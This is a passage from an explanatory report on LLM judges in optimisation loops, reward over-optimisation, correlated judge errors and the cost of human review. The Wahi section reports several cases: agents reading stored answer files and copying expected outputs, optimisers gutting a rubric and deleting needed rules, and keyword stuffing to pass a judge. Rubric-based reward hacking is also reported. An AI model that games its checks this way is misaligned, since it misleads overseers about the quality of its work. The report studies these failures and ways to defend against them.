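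They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The true score R, according to the large reward model, followed

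R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For large n, the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is about log n − 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2, when the program picks the best of about 150 answers. With the best of 60,000, d is about 3.2 and a third of the gain is lost, although the proxy score is still rising. Reinforcement learning moves a model much further from the original, but over-optimisation also happens at a greater distance.

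Proxies gave better results when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy was hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the same proxy but did not over-optimise more. Penalising the model for moving away from its original version had the same effect as stopping early.

Later researchers found the same pattern in *direct* methods, which train a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' second formula to results from these methods, so the problem remains even without a reward model.

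Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows, the attainable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

Developers should therefore let K grow about as fast as log M, because further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the attainable gain by only about 40%. The rule fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very closely. But its proof assumes developers choose the comparisons in advance, so it doesn't cover renewed feedback like Ye and Benton's, where the expert judges outputs that training has just produced.

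The same curve appears when a judge scores answers against a written rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 8 billion weights on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both marked the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The two scores rose together until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, GPT-4o mini's score had climbed to 72% and Claude's had fallen. On science questions, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak. If GPT-4o mini had only been lenient by a fixed amount, the two scores would have kept moving together.

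Yang and colleagues then removed a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step so that the model couldn't rely on the same easy points. Removing half raised Claude's average score late in training by 2 points on medicine and 7 on science, which reduced the decline but did not stop it.

A stronger judge reduces reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) took the criteria that a model had just learned to satisfy according to its training judge, and measured the share that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a much stronger open model, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion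 or giving credit for a claim that the answer only implied.

But no judge can enforce a criterion that the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges given the rubric preferred the trained model to the original, even when it had been trained with a strong judge, while judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise. The bill company could get the same result from a rubric that gives points for mentioning the rate, the clause and the deadline but deducts none for false statements.

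All these experiments used a stronger model in place of people. They are good evidence for the shape of the curve, but they can't show at which step people would start to prefer an earlier version.

### Ten loops in production

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops at work on ten test suites. Nine covered contracts and compliance documents, and the tenth rated code quality. In each loop, a model rewrote a prompt, a program reran the suite, and the better-scoring prompt was kept. Wahi counts eleven kinds of failure, although the paper's catalogue lists twelve, and divides them into biased judges, faulty scoring programs, wrong reference labels and reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task.

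In the first case, the loop was tuning the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, to bring its ratings closer to the reference ratings. The optimiser replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote loose prose with no ratings. The scoring program couldn't parse this and filled in a 3 for everything without warning. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the prompt without a rubric, and only a human audit caught the fault.

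Giving every item a score of 3 can easily produce a smaller average error than using a real judge. Suppose experts rate four pieces of code 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a generous judge rates them 4, 4, 4 and 5. The judge is off by 1.25 points on average, while a constant 3 is off by 0.5.

The second case began with a mistake in the labels. A program converted reviewers' feedback into reference answers by looking for a particular piece of text. When the text was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses that the law required. The agent flagged this, but the judge followed the wrong label and marked it as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which improved the score but made the agent worse at its job.

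In the third case, agents could access files on the machine where the tests ran, including saved results from earlier runs, and they found the expected answers and copied them. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We will output this exact string." These runs scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases, but the same agent scored 68.1% after Wahi removed the saved files and the file tools. On six suites, every run that could read the answers scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

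Wahi discovered the copying through a badly written test case. Its reference answer required the agent to report a full stop in a standard introduction as a serious violation. No honest reading of the contract leads to that answer, so an agent that gave it must have seen the answer somewhere.

The fourth case required no access to anything. One judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave a lot of weight to certain legal terms. The optimiser had the agent open every explanation with a fixed passage full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding violations did not improve. The bill assistant's fall in specificity was a milder form of the same problem.

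Other failures came from the judges. One judge rated a program's robustness 4 out of 5. An expert rated it 1 because the program never released the memory it used and would eventually crash. Another judge failed an agent for reporting an illegal three-year contract term instead of a stray semicolon in the same clause.

Wahi also tried to make the code judge better, over six rounds on 54 directories of code.

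| Round | Change to the judge | Ratings that exactly match the reference | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on the score for memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Instructions to verify step by step | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on the score for a second kind of leak | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons first, score last | 51.9% | 0.57 |

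Only the last change helped. A judge that gives its score first tends to write reasons that justify it. Wahi concludes that constraints on what a judge can do work better than advice about what to value, which is plausible but rests on very few cases. The gain is five directories over round 5 and three over the original rubric. Experts rated only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to match the experts rated the other 39, so the table mostly shows agreement between two models.

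The rest of the study has similar limits. It has one author, who also designed the remedies, and all the models came from one family. The suites held between 9 and 100 cases, each pass rate came from a single run, and nobody outside can repeat the work because the systems are private. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how common each failure is. The individual cases are more convincing, since each has a clear mechanism and one case is enough to show that a failure can happen.

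### Fixed checks and planted cases

Different defences catch different failures.

| Failure | What can catch it | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt memorises test cases | A held-out set | Mistakes that the judge also misses on new cases |
| A change breaks the prompt or the scoring | Fixed checks | Faults for which nobody wrote a check |
| The agent copies stored answers | Removing file access, planted cases | An agent that copies only some answers |
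| Wording that pleases the judge | New human labels, sometimes a stronger judge | Mistakes that the judges or reviewers share |
| Wrong reference labels | Reviewers who recheck the labels | Labels that nobody rechecks |
| The judge ranks a trivial fault above a serious one | New human labels | Cases between audits |
| The suite lacks a criterion or a kind of customer | People who look outside the suite | Needs that nobody reports |

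Testing a prompt on held-out cases shows whether it has memorised its training cases. On Wahi's largest suite, one round of optimisation raised the score by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 on the 19 held-out ones, so the improvement probably did not come from memorisation. Most of the other held-out sets had only four to eight cases. A held-out set does not reveal a judge's mistakes if the same judge marks it. The bill assistant's false 87% would appear on held-out bills too, and an explanation stuffed with legal terms would still pass.

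Wahi's main remedy is to take the final decision away from the judge. One model diagnoses the failures, a second drafts a change and a third reviews it, but none of them can apply it. A fixed program first rejects any change that adds too many edits or examples, tells the agent to read files, or stops the prompt from working, and the reviewing model can't overrule a rejection. After a change goes in, the program reruns the suite and reverses it if the pass rate falls.

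In about fifty rounds, Wahi logged 13 rejections and reversals. Six were changes that the reviewing model approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three told the agent to use tools it shouldn't use. Two broke the limit on examples, apparently because the optimiser's instructions allowed more examples than the program did. One was the gutted prompt, which Wahi says a person caught. The last was the agent that copied the stored answers.

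The fixed program also uses little compute. In one run, drafting and reviewing a change used about 15,000 tokens, while rerunning the suite used about 45 million, so rejecting bad changes before the rerun saves many tokens. But the rerun uses the same scores as the optimiser. A change that stuffs explanations with keywords raises the pass rate, so this rule would keep it. Wahi lists three failures that have no mechanical remedy, including the judge that gives too much weight to the semicolon and one that rejects sound explanations in unfamiliar words.

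Wahi also turned the accidental test case into a deliberate one. A *canary case* is a test that an agent can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score is a reason to investigate. The bill company could store a bill that comes to $92.80 under any reading of the tariff but record the answer as $417.35. An assistant that returns $417.35 has read the answer key. The team should keep this bill out of the optimiser's feedback, or the optimiser may write a rule to produce that figure.

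Fixed checks can be too strict as well as too loose. One of Wahi's scoring programs rejected correct quotations that left out standard wording, because they shared too few words with the reference. OpenAI has found a similar problem in coding benchmarks, where tests often accept only one particular fix when others would also work.

### Code that passes its tests

Fixed checks can also pass work that people would reject, even when nobody is gaming them. METR (2026) tested this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects, where a program marks each fix by running tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 fixes by models, most of which had passed the tests. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written each fix. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that had passed the tests.

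METR scaled that figure to allow for reviewers' inconsistency, because the maintainers approved only 68% of 47 human fixes that their projects had already accepted. Some of the models' rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and the models had no chance to respond to comments, as a human programmer would. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also reports that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems have appeared in training data. The exact rejection rate is therefore a poor guide to current models, but code could pass any set of tests and still not be useful.

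Flaws that automatic checks miss matter more in a loop, because each accepted change becomes the starting point for the next. If a billing company let a coding agent rewrite its tariff lookup and accepted every change that passed the tests, it could end up with a program that gives the right totals on stored bills but that its own developers can't maintain.

### Judges from another family

Another defence is to add a second judge from a different company, on the theory that wording that misleads one model won't mislead the other. Yang and colleagues' results support this to some extent, since the score from Claude fell while the score from GPT-4o mini kept rising. But Claude was much the stronger model, and two judges of similar ability may share many of their mistakes.

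*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When one model graded another by comparing answers, it overrated models weaker than itself because it counted shared mistakes as correct.

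A panel of judges is less useful than its size suggests. If k judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. For Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the questions. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never take the total above 2.6.

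Most of Kohli's judges are old models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three more recent ones from rival companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on picking the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges that are each wrong on 8% of questions would both be wrong on about 0.6%. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 5%, so when one is wrong, the other is wrong too more than half the time.

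Hossain and colleagues found that judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same company did. Combining strong and weak judges gave more independent votes, but their majority was right slightly less often than the majority of the three strong judges. The test covered 400 pairs of answers, none of them tuned to please a judge. A second judge is still worth having because it costs little to run and will catch some tricks, but the bill company shouldn't treat agreement between two judges as a reviewer's confirmation.

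A judge loses all its independence if it also works inside the product. *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz) describes this problem in search systems, where models now help to choose the documents and also mark the results. Suppose the bill assistant writes up to five answers to each bill and sends the first one that the judge passes. If each attempt is independent, about 92% of the answers it sends are right, up from 80% without the judge. But the same judge would then pass more than 99.9% of them, because the assistant has already discarded the answers that the judge failed, so the score is useless as a measure of the product.

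Dietz expects this to spread as more developers build judges into their systems. Developers can also build in the protections a team might try, such as several judges, hidden labels or varied prompts. Dietz therefore recommends fresh human judgement in every cycle, which developers can't build into a product in the same way. The argument comes from a position paper without new experiments, but the bill example suggests that it doesn't need many.

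### Letting a judge train itself within limits

When their self-training run levelled off, Simonds and colleagues blamed a judge that never improved. *RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge itself. The judge checks an answer against a list of written rules, giving its reasons and a yes or no for each rule. A copy of the same model then scores those reasons from 0 to 4, without using human labels, and training raises that score. After each step the copy receives the judge's new weights, so the two change together.

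An earlier design, in which the copy also answered yes or no, failed because training taught the model to answer yes more often in both roles. The model's score rose from 0.47 to 0.70 while its accuracy stayed at 73%. When the copy used a scale from 0 to 4 instead, accuracy rose from 72% to 79%.

The loop still couldn't run indefinitely. The table shows the main 9-billion-weight model at the start, at the stopping point Liu and colleagues chose, and at the end.

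| Measure | Start | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on hard rules | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Accuracy on the full set of rules | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Accuracy on medical answers | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Correlation with people's ratings of summaries | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

A developer who watched only the first row would have carried on to the end. Liu and colleagues chose step 130 with a different measure, which they calculated on 100 prompts with human-verified labels:

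(judge's accuracy + 2 × (1 − copy's average error)) / 3.

Training compares the copy's scores for two sets of reasons, so an error in either score can distort the comparison. Accuracy on hard rules was highest at step 180, but stopping there would have produced a judge that beat its starting level on only two of four outside benchmarks. At step 130, it did so on all four.

*RecurSE* is the best evidence here that a model can improve for a while using its own scores. A larger model with 27 billion weights hardly declined by the end of a shorter run. But the rules stayed fixed, and without the human-verified labels on the 100 prompts nobody would have known when to stop. The method might work for a judge that looks for missing refund deadlines, because that rule is clear, but it would not help with a rule the company hasn't thought of yet.

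### Periodic audits and needs outside the suite

In a periodic audit, reviewers label a random sample of the current version's answers and compare their labels with the judge's. This would have revealed the bill assistant's fall in specificity and the stuffed explanations, since neither makes the answers better. Reviewers could also have found the missing tax clauses by rereading the reference labels. An audit works only if the team stops the loop when a version fails and goes back to the last version that passed.

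Audits can fail too. A loop can make many changes between two audits, and a small sample will miss rare failures. Reviewers can also be fooled in the same way a judge can. In Wen and colleagues' study, readers approved more wrong answers after the model was trained than before, which is another reason for the bill company's reviewers to check the total before they read the explanation.

Even a perfect audit covers only what customers have already asked. Teams usually build their test suites from past traces, which contain the bills people uploaded and the questions they thought the assistant could answer. If a supplier introduces a tariff whose price changes every half hour, earlier traces will contain no such bills, and an optimiser could delete the instruction for handling them without lowering the score. Neither a held-out set from the same traces nor a second judge would reveal the damage.

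Some needs leave little or no record in the traces. If the assistant can't read photographs of paper bills, customers who have only paper bills will try once or not at all, and the logs will hold a few failed uploads or nothing. Customers who want to know whether to change supplier but see no place to ask will leave just as little evidence. Adding cases from the logs makes the suite better at measuring how well the assistant serves the customers who stayed. To find out about the others, someone has to read complaints, listen to calls to the support line or ask people why they stopped using the assistant.

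## What human review costs and where to spend it

Calibration sets, audits and corrected reference labels all take reviewers' time, which can cost $15 or $400 an hour. A team that knows the hourly price, the minutes per item and the cost of a mistake can work out which outputs are worth having a person review.

### Hourly pay

General annotators earn the least. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a median wage of $15 an hour from a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. The union has an interest in publicizing low pay, but its findings on training and time should worry anyone who buys cheap labels. 87% of the workers regularly got tasks without adequate training, and more than half of those whose tasks came with time estimates thought the estimates were often too short for accurate work.

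Specialists can earn many times more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, lists offers of $400 an hour for lawyers, $170 for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. These rates are at the top of the market. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gives a median of $50 across 3,262 rates advertised in early December 2026, so the bill reviewer's $60 is ordinary.

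The price also depends heavily on the recruiter. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* shows a median of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The platforms may be hiring for different jobs, but the gap is also wide within medicine and nursing, at $180 for Handshake AI and $37 for Invisible. Pay is weak evidence of skill, so a team should test reviewers on answers whose correctness it has already settled, as OpenAI did before it hired people to label the steps of mathematical solutions. It should also expect to pay a platform's fee on top of the worker's rate.

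In January, Angelo (2026) reported in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* that Mercor, which recruits contractors for AI companies, gave its average rate as $86 an hour and paid out about $2 million a day. By August it was paying more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each per day, or an hour and a half of work at the January rate. Contractors also produce training material, so not all of this money pays for review. Still, better automatic judges have not yet reduced the demand for people's judgement.

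### Minutes per item

The time per item varies as much as the pay. In one experiment, crowdworkers took about 54 seconds to tag a short quotation. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI asked experts to compare models' work with a professional's on tasks such as writing a legal brief or building a spreadsheet, drawn from 44 occupations. An expert took 109 minutes on average to assess a model's work on a task for the first time.

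The next table combines these times with different rates of pay.

| What the reviewer assesses | Time | Pay per hour | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short quotation, at the data workers' median pay | 54 seconds | $15 | $0.23 |
| An answer about an electricity bill | 6 minutes | $60 | $6 |
| A professional document, at median US wages | 109 minutes | $47 | $86 |
| The same document, at Mercor's January average | 109 minutes | $86 | $156 |
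| The same document, at the top rate for lawyers | 109 minutes | $400 | $727 |

Patwardhan and colleagues used the wages in the third row, but note that these wages probably understate the cost of their experts, who had 14 years of experience on average.

The number of reviews multiplies these costs. For each of 220 tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues took three outputs from each model and had three experts grade each one, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At more than an hour per comparison, that is about a year's work for one person per model, and they compared seven models. Using three experts was sensible, because two experts agreed only 71% of the time. By the same calculation as for OpenAI's contractors, a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. An automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and Patwardhan and colleagues offer it as a cheap aid but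 not a full substitute.

The budget should also include developers' time. Husain and Shankar estimate that evaluation took 60% to 80% of development time on their own projects. Willison (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, quotes their advice to expect most of the effort to go into understanding failures, not into building automatic checks. If a developer spent 500 hours building the bill assistant at $75 an hour, evaluation at that share would cost between $22,500 and $30,000.

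### When checking costs as much as doing

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how much time a model saves once a person has to check its work. In their simplest case, an expert asks the model for a document, reviews it and does the whole task by hand if the model's version isn't good enough. If w is the share of documents that are good enough, the expected time is

model's time + review time + (1 − w) × time to do the task by hand.

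Experts took 404 minutes to do the tasks by hand, and GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, so it was 90 times as fast. But its documents beat the expert's only 39% of the time. If an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing the model's work and redoes the task the other 61% of the time, the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The expert with the model is then only 1.12 times as fast as the expert alone. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the expert would have finished sooner without the model.

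The calculation underestimates the time GPT-5 saves because it assumes the expert redoes every document that loses to a professional's. Other experts who re-examined the losing documents rated only about 29% of them as bad or worse. If the expert redid only that 29%, the average task would take about 185 minutes, making the expert 2.2 times as fast as when working alone. About 3% of the losing documents, or roughly one in 55 of all GPT-5's documents, were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The calculation doesn't include the consequences of such mistakes.

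Current models are much better than GPT-5, so w is higher now, but a higher w does not shorten review. Even if every document were good enough, an expert who spent 109 minutes reviewing each one would be only 3.6 times as fast as one working alone. As models improve, review takes up a larger share of the remaining time, and the only way to save much more is to review faster or review less.

The bill company has already reached that limit, because its reviewer has to redo the assistant's whole job to check an answer. If a reviewer checked every answer, the company would be paying both a person and the assistant's provider for the same work.

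### The bill company's budget

The company's judge fails 2,200 of the month's 10,000 answers, and 1,400 of those are wrong. If reviewers read only the failed answers, the 600 wrong answers that the judge passes would go out unreviewed. A random audit of 300 passed answers should find about 23 of them.

| Plan | Hours | Cost | Wrong answers found | Cost per wrong answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
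| Review every answer | 1,000 | $60,000 | 2,000 | $30 |
| Review what the judge fails | 220 | $13,200 | 1,400 | $9 |
| Audit 300 answers that the judge passes | 30 | $1,800 | about 23 | $78 |

The audit measures how many wrong answers the judge passes, so it can be worthwhile even though it looks like poor value. If 23 of 300 passed answers are wrong, the month's 7,800 passed answers probably include between 400 and 880 wrong ones. Without the audit, the company wouldn't know whether the number was 60 or 2,000.

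Whether the other plans are worth their cost depends on what a mistake costs. Correcting an answer pays for itself only if

chance that the answer is wrong × loss from a wrong answer > cost of the review.

In the earlier table of failures, wrong answers cost customers $12,800 a month, or $6.40 each on average. An answer that the judge fails has a 64% chance of being wrong, so reviewing it costs $6 to prevent an average loss of about $4. Reviewing every answer would cost nearly five times the customers' total losses. The savings to customers wouldn't justify that expense, but the company may have other reasons for it, such as complaints or a regulator's rules.

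Review is much better value when it leads to a change in the assistant. Reading the first 100 bills cost $600 and led to the new instruction on night rates, which fixed a mistake that had been costing customers $4,800 a month. Without the instruction, the company would have to correct 800 answers a month by hand to get the same result.

It can therefore review a sample to measure the assistant's accuracy and find the causes of its errors. Suppose reviewers read a random 200 of the answers that the judge failed and a random 300 of those it passed. They would find about 127 wrong answers in the first group and 23 in the second. Each answer in the first group represents 11 answers and each in the second represents 26, so the estimated totals would be about 1,400 and 600 wrong answers, or 2,000 altogether. The assistant's estimated accuracy would be 80%, plus or minus about 2.8 points. A simple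 random sample of 500 answers would also cost $3,000, but its margin of error would be 3.5 points.

That leaves about 2,000 flagged answers that nobody reads, nearly two-thirds of them wrong. The company could send them anyway with a warning, or withhold them and tell customers that it can't check their bills. Withholding them takes no reviewer time but turns away more than 700 customers whose answers were right. Improving the judge or fixing the assistant would reduce that number.

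### Choosing what people see

Once a team reads only some outputs, the way it chooses them decides which mistakes it can find.

| Way of choosing | What it does well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Estimates how common failures are and shows kinds that nobody expected | Rare failures, unless the sample is large |
| Flagged by the judge | Finds the most wrong answers per hour | Any mistake that the judge passes |
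| Most uncertain | Shows where the criteria are unclear | Mistakes that the judge makes consistently |
| Highest stakes | Prevents the most expensive mistakes | Small losses that affect many people |

To find uncertain cases, the bill company could run its judge five times on each answer and send reviewers the answers with split verdicts. These answers help improve the judge's instructions, but a judge whose instructions don't mention refund deadlines will pass the same bad answer all five times. Using several judges doesn't solve the problem either, because models share mistakes. In Ye and Benton's experiments, picking uncertain outputs was no better than picking at random.

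Choosing which answers to review by their stakes is the easiest approach to justify financially. Suppose 300 bills a month involve large disputed sums, a wrong answer on one costs the customer $150, and the assistant gets 20% of them wrong. The expected loss is $30 a bill, five times the price of a review. Checking all 300 would cost $1,800 and could prevent up to $9,000 in losses. But a reviewer who saw only these bills could miss an error that costs 800 smaller households $6 each.

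Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, encountered the limits of both flagged and random samples. They used GPT-4o to label 3,149 emails from the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees open-source software, by the reasons people gave when judging a project. The six categories of reasons included the health of a project's community. On a test set of 120 emails that two experts had labelled, the model's F1 scores ranged from 0.74 to 1.00. One of the researchers then read 60 randomly chosen passages that the model had put in each category. Depending on the category, between 8% and 54% did not belong.

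Part of the explanation is probably that the researchers deliberately filled the test set with emails that fitted the categories. Suppose a labeller catches 90% of the emails that fit and wrongly includes 10% of those that don't. If half the test emails fit, 90% of its positive labels are right. If one in ten of the real emails fits, only half of its positive labels are right. In the same way, the bill company's balanced test set would overstate the share of its judge's alarms that are right.

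Dunivin and colleagues then had the model recheck each positive label and reject the bad ones, using a prompt that described the errors the researchers had found. This raised F1 by 0.04 to 0.25, but it could not recover emails the model had wrongly left out, because the recheck covered only positive labels. The researchers tested the whole process on 150 random passages and added the audited positives for categories that rarely appeared in that sample.

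The bill company needs the same combination, because only reviewing a random sample of the passed answers would reveal a new kind of mistake or a fall in the judge's specificity. The company should also record how it chose each trace. Nearly two-thirds of flagged answers are wrong, so someone who later pools all the labels could easily conclude that the assistant is far worse than it is.

### Labels that a model has drafted

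Researchers have used models to reduce the cost of labelling since at least 2021. A common compromise is to have the model draft a label and a person approve it, which seems to save time while keeping a person in charge.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied how AI suggestions affected the way 410 crowdworkers tagged text. The main task was to tag 200 quotations from community meetings in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic, using 20 tags such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people tagged each quotation, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided, while the others saw tags suggested by GPT-4, shown as text, as text with a note that AI had produced them, or already highlighted on the page.

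| Measure | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's tags that the majority also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's tags | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per quotation | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |

GPT-4's tags didn't change, so its apparent improvement came entirely from the people marking it. The suggestions didn't save time, although the groups that saw them had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions were more confident in their labels, and telling them that the tags came from AI made little difference. The suggestions could have a large effect on conclusions. Unaided people gave the tag "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotations, while people who saw suggestions gave it to 19.

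The result applies best to subjective work by crowdworkers. Schroeder and colleagues say that experts might resist the suggestions more. A tariff expert can also check a total against a price list, but there is no similar check for the theme of a quotation. Some participants may have had good reason to change their minds, since a suggestion could include a tag they had overlooked. The experiment doesn't show how often this happened, because the only standard for a correct tag was what other people chose.

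Even a moderate effect would spoil a calibration set. In the bill company's set of 200 answers, the judge wrongly passed 12 and wrongly failed 16. Suppose reviewers see the judge's verdict first and accept half of its mistakes. They would then label 42 answers as wrong, 36 of which the judge failed, and 158 as right, 150 of which the judge passed. The judge's specificity would appear to be 86% instead of 70%, its sensitivity 95% instead of 90%, and its raw agreement with reviewers 93% instead of 86%. Nothing in the labels would reveal the error.

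Reviewers should therefore record their own verdict on calibration and audit cases before they see the judge's. The page can then show the judge's reasons and let reviewers change their minds, as long as it saves both their original and revised verdicts. Showing the judge's draft first does less harm when reviewers are only looking for examples to improve a prompt, because nobody will use those labels to measure the judge.

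### Fatigue and queues

Reviewers also get worse when the work is repetitive and nearly everything they see is fine. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told The Register that human review isn't the gold standard companies think it is, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes him as saying that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after many false ones.

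Brandwine is giving an experienced engineer's opinion, without measurements. Hembree also points out that Amazon sells agents and would benefit if customers stopped having people review what agents do. Amazon's alternative is to give every agent its own identity, limit what it can do, log its actions and hold the person who deployed it responsible for its mistakes, but someone still has to notice those mistakes.

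In the bill company's audit of passed answers, a reviewer sees about 12 right answers for every wrong one. If boredom makes the reviewer miss 30% of the wrong ones, the audit will find 16 mistakes instead of 23, and the company will estimate that the judge passed 420 wrong answers when the true number is 600. The company can measure how many mistakes its reviewer misses by mixing in 30 answers it already knows to be wrong, which adds three hours and $180. If the reviewer catches 21 of them, the company can divide the 16 mistakes by 0.7 to recover the true count of about 23, though 30 cases give only a rough estimate of the miss rate. The planted answers may also help the reviewer stay alert, because they raise the share of wrong answers from 8% to 16%.

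Queues are the other consequence of volume. Waits grow long well before the work exceeds the reviewers' capacity. If answers arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, a standard result in queueing theory gives the average wait before a single reviewer starts on an answer:

wait = average review time × u / (1 − u),

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that the work fills. With 6-minute reviews, the wait is 24 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, nearly two hours at 95% and almost ten hours at 99%. A company that keeps its reviewers fully occupied to save money will therefore keep its customers waiting.

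If output outgrows review capacity, the backlog never clears. Suppose the company has two reviewers with a combined 320 hours a month, and checking all the flagged answers plus the audit takes 250 hours. If traffic grows by 10% a month, the work exceeds 320 hours in the third month. By the end of the sixth, the backlog is 264 hours and a newly flagged answer waits more than three weeks, so the customer's refund deadline may pass before anyone checks it. A fixed sample of 500 answers a month would take 50 hours however much traffic grew.

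People under this pressure may check less. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 full-time computer workers in the United States, Britain and Australia. They estimated that AI saved them 11 hours a week and that they spent 6.4 hours on what Glean calls "botsitting", which includes giving AI background information, checking its output and fixing its mistakes. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* attributes 2.2 of those hours to supervising output and 1.7 to debugging it. Of the AI users surveyed, 41% sometimes delivered work they couldn't explain, and 12% passed on output they believed was wrong.

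These are workers' own estimates, and Glean sells software meant to give AI the background information it lacks. We also can't tell from the survey whether heavier workloads caused the careless checking. One comparison is relevant to managing reviewers. The share of workers who admitted to passing on work they hadn't properly checked or understood was 74% where employers measured only productivity, and modestly lower but still high, at 64%, where they also measured quality.

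When reviewers fall behind, the company should have them read fewer answers and still spend 6 minutes on each. Suppose they have 25 hours to review a random sample of answers from an assistant that is right 80% of the time. At 6 minutes each, they can label 250 answers and estimate its accuracy to within 5 points. At 3 minutes each, they can label 500, but if rushing makes them mislabel one answer in ten, the assistant will appear to be right 74% of the time, plus or minus 4 points. That range is narrower but doesn't include the true figure, and more rushed labels would only narrow it further around 74%.

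### Matching the review to the task

Whether a person should check each output or only a sample depends on how much a mistake costs. For the bill company, checking an answer picked at random is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than $30, and checking a flagged answer if a mistake costs more than about $9.

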